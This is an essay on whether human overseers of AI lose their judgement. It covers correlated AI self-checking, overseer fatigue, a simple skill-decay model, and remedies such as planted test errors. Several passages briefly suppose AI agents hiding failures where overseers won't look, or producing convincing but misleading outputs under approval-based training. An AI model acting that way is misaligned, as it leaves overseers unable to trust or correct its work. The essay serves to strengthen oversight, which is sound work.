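An accountant with a calculator doesn't need to be good at long division. Research reviews in the 1980s even concluded that pupils who used calculators in lessons didn't get worse at calculating, whether they were tested with a calculator or with pencil and paper.

On this view, oversight should be judged by how many bad outputs get through. If a person and an AI together catch more of them than the person would alone, time spent practising without AI is mostly wasted. The model by Gan and Gan supports this up to a point. In it, the organisation with the best automated checker stops paying for practice, yet even when the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, the organisation misses only 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. Organisations can also prepare for a checker failure without keeping skilled people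 in reserve, by having a second checker, delaying decisions or suspending the service.

An AI that helps people judge its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may have the same misconceptions as the AI being judged, whereas a calculator is independent of the accounts it helps to check. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 outputs. An independent checker that catches 80% of them leaves 2. If a copy of the same AI does the checking, and half of the mistakes come from beliefs the two share, it will catch none of those 5 and 80% of the others, leaving 6. The second system looks just as reassuring from the outside, because the AI and its checker agree on nearly everything.

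Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing safety research are likely to make related mistakes when they share weights and training data, so a hundred studies by such agents may provide much less evidence than they appear to. Questioning an AI about its own answer can expose some of its mistakes, as Recchia and colleagues found, but it can't replace an outside check.

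The outside check can be a program, such as the proof checker Lean, which can verify an AI's proof for someone who can't follow it. Where no such program exists, some people must be able to judge without the AI, if only to find out whether its help is any good. They could be a small group of experts who write test questions for everyone else. The calculator argument may therefore hold for most reviewers but not for the profession as a whole.

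Calculators have also changed little in decades. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says that they took a generation to weaken mental arithmetic, while AI now overtakes its supervisors within months. That speed is a reason to expect people's knowledge to go out of date quickly, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost the ability to judge.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

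Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. People using an agent have their own work to finish, and must also approve the agent's actions, follow its plan and foresee what could go wrong. As the requests for approval keep coming, people stop reading them closely. They also do less of the searching, doubting and comparing that exercises their judgement.

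The AI may then adapt to its tired overseers. If a company trains it on their approvals as a sign of success, the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers are more likely to approve these carelessly, which produces more misleading training data. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide a failure there.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence is stronger for some steps of its argument than for others. The claim that people accept wrong suggestions and take shortcuts is well supported. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of developers who supervise software agents. Passi is also an author of the position paper. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed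 that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study doesn't show whether the same developers were better judges before they had agents.

There is less evidence that people lose abilities permanently. Mitchell and colleagues mention reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't measure how well they judge. The colonoscopy studies give more direct evidence, but they don't settle whether the doctors lost any skill.

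Aviation provides better evidence that skills fade without practice. In simulator tests that Gan and Gan describe, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. These were not randomised experiments, and cockpit automation isn't a language model, but an overseer mostly needs thinking skills, which faded more than manual control.

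It is still a hypothesis that overseers' declining judgement makes the AI more misleading, which then makes their judgement decline further. Nobody has observed this whole feedback loop. In one experiment, training on human approval made language models' wrong answers more convincing, but the raters were alert, and the effect doesn't depend on anyone's judgement getting worse.

The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is also too general. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate on average over several rounds, although this may be because weaker raters left. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as planted errors and regular unaided work, make sense only if people can keep their skill while overseeing AI. Their evidence fits the narrower claim that people get no practice from approving work without really judging it.

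One reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns something for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real and gives a reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but nobody has yet followed overseers long enough to see whether they manage it.

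### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Go and chess players are the best evidence that a stronger machine doesn't have to make people worse, but they had several advantages that overseers often lack.

A finished game of Go has a clear winner under known rules. Some AI work has similarly clear criteria, such as writing a formal proof or a program with a complete specification. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether a collection of test results shows that a new AI is safe to release.

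Players also find out quickly whether they were right. The game ends within hours or days, and an engine can mark every move in minutes. But the effects of a transport plan take years to appear, and a security hole may stay hidden until someone exploits it. In most sciences, people eventually correct their mistakes by trying things out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in safety research the correction could come too late, because people might discover that a system was dangerous only after releasing it.

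Training rewards a Go engine for winning games, not for convincing a student that a move was good. Language models learn partly from human approval, so the mistakes they still make tend to be ones people don't notice, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. These mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which tells the AI under test that it is being tested for scheming, and a human reviewer might never think to check for that.

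Finally, tournaments reward players for what they can do alone, whereas most employers reward reviewers for how much work they finish. A reviewer who takes an hour to judge something without AI will usually look slow. This is the easiest of the four conditions to change, because employers decide what to reward. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

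The game also stayed the same while the engines improved, so a player's old knowledge remained useful, whereas an overseer's task changes with the AI. The World Economic Forum notes that the best system in 2023 solved under 5% of the problems in a well-known software test, while leading systems now solve well over 90% of a human-checked subset. People who had learned to spot the first system's mistakes would need to learn to spot different ones in later systems.

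### How much unaided practice would be enough?

A simple model with invented numbers helps with this question. Let p be the share of cases that a person judges alone and then gets feedback on. Each of these cases adds g to the person's skill, and each case delegated to the AI removes d. The average change per case is:

change in skill = p × g − (1 − p) × d

Skill stays level when the two parts are equal, which gives:

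p = d / (g + d)

Suppose a judge's skill, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 0.02 points with each case judged alone and falls by 0.005 points with each case delegated. The judge must then judge 20% of cases alone (0.005 / 0.025) to stay at the same level. Over 1,000 cases, the 200 judged alone add four points and the 800 delegated remove four. A judge who handles only 10% alone gains two points and loses four and a half.

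The answer depends on the ratio of g to d, which nobody has measured for overseers.

| Situation | g | d | Share to judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20% |
| Poor feedback | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Good feedback, and a skill that fades slowly | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5% |

Keeping the overseer's skill constant may not be enough if the AI's mistakes get harder to spot. If the skill an overseer needs rises by r with each case, the share of cases the overseer must judge alone becomes (d + r) / (g + d). With good feedback and r at 0.005, that share doubles to 40%. If r is greater than g, the overseer falls behind even when judging every case alone.

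*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) derives a formula of the same form from a model of a firm that uses AI. Workers keep their skill when the share of work that goes through them is γ / (φπ + γ), where γ is the rate of skill loss, φ the rate of learning and π the chance that the AI fails. The failure rate matters because workers get to practise when the AI isn't working. If γ is 0.005 and φ is 0.2, the share is again 20% when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 71% when it fails only 1% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore makes the skill harder to keep, and gives the firm less reason to pay to preserve it, since the worker will seldom need to take over.

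This result depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues also find that if people learn mainly by watching the AI do the task well, the required share no longer changes with reliability. Go players seem to have learned partly in this way. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) leaves out this kind of learning. Its model assumes that AI help replaces a person's effort one for one, and therefore that more help leads to less skill.

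The simple model also leaves out that skill levels off, that old skills may fade more slowly than new ones, and that a person can learn something from a delegated case by reading the result carefully. It is still useful for comparing safeguards, because each safeguard changes either the share of cases a person judges alone or how much the person learns from them.

### Practice without AI

If a case takes a judge 30 minutes alone and 6 minutes with AI, judging 20 of every 100 cases alone would raise the total time per 100 cases from 10 hours to 18.

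Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months and pass a test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Such policies are hard to enforce without records. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors later found that the regulator had limited means of knowing how often pilots did so.

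Practice also has to begin before anything goes wrong. In an example by Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To avoid falling below the minimum skill required in the meantime, they need to start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum. An organisation that retrains people only after its AI fails will be short of skill until the training takes effect.

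The bigger problem is feedback. Unaided practice keeps up error detection only if someone other than the AI knows the right answers.

### Test cases with known answers

Organisations can get reliable feedback by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in the work that people review. Each canary directly tests whether the reviewer can detect an error. The organisation also has to include work known to be good, so that it can count false alarms.

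The model suggests that a few planted cases can measure a reviewer's skill but won't maintain it. If the reviewer judged no other cases alone, reaching 20% of the total would take 25 planted cases for every 100 real ones. If planted cases made up 2% of the total, the reviewer's skill would still fall by four and a half points per 1,000 cases.

Even measuring a reviewer's detection rate takes many cases. A reviewer who catches half of 100 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so a decline of a few points would go unnoticed. Gan and Gan add that such tests measure only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer could do well on them and still miss the strange mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. And if managers use the scores to rank staff, people may learn to spot the test cases instead of the errors.

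### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer could give them practice on every case with little extra effort. Singh and colleagues report that some employers already do something similar. Shell, for instance, requires people early in their careers to frame a problem before using AI.

A first answer counts as practice only if the person thought about it, and in the experiments on AI advice, deciding before seeing the advice did little by itself to improve learning. If a reviewer records a first answer on every case but thinks properly about only one in ten, in the model this is the same as judging 10% of cases alone, and skill declines. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests making experts give detailed reasons or list the ways a decision might fail, which makes it harder to answer without thinking, unless another AI writes the reasons.

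First answers also leave a record of how people judge without help. The organisation can use planted cases, and cases where the truth comes out later, to check whether its reviewers' unaided accuracy is falling. Planted cases would also provide the feedback that first answers lack.

All these measures cost money now to prevent a loss that managers may never see, because their accounts show the savings on wages but not the skills their staff have lost. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) draws on what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap, in which AI leaves workers worse off over their careers than they would have been without it. This can happen when whoever decides how much to use the AI plans less far ahead than the workers do.

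A regulator could instead require staff to detect at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker fails. In Gan and Gan's model, this rule adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15%, so the firms with the best AI would gain the most from avoiding the rule.
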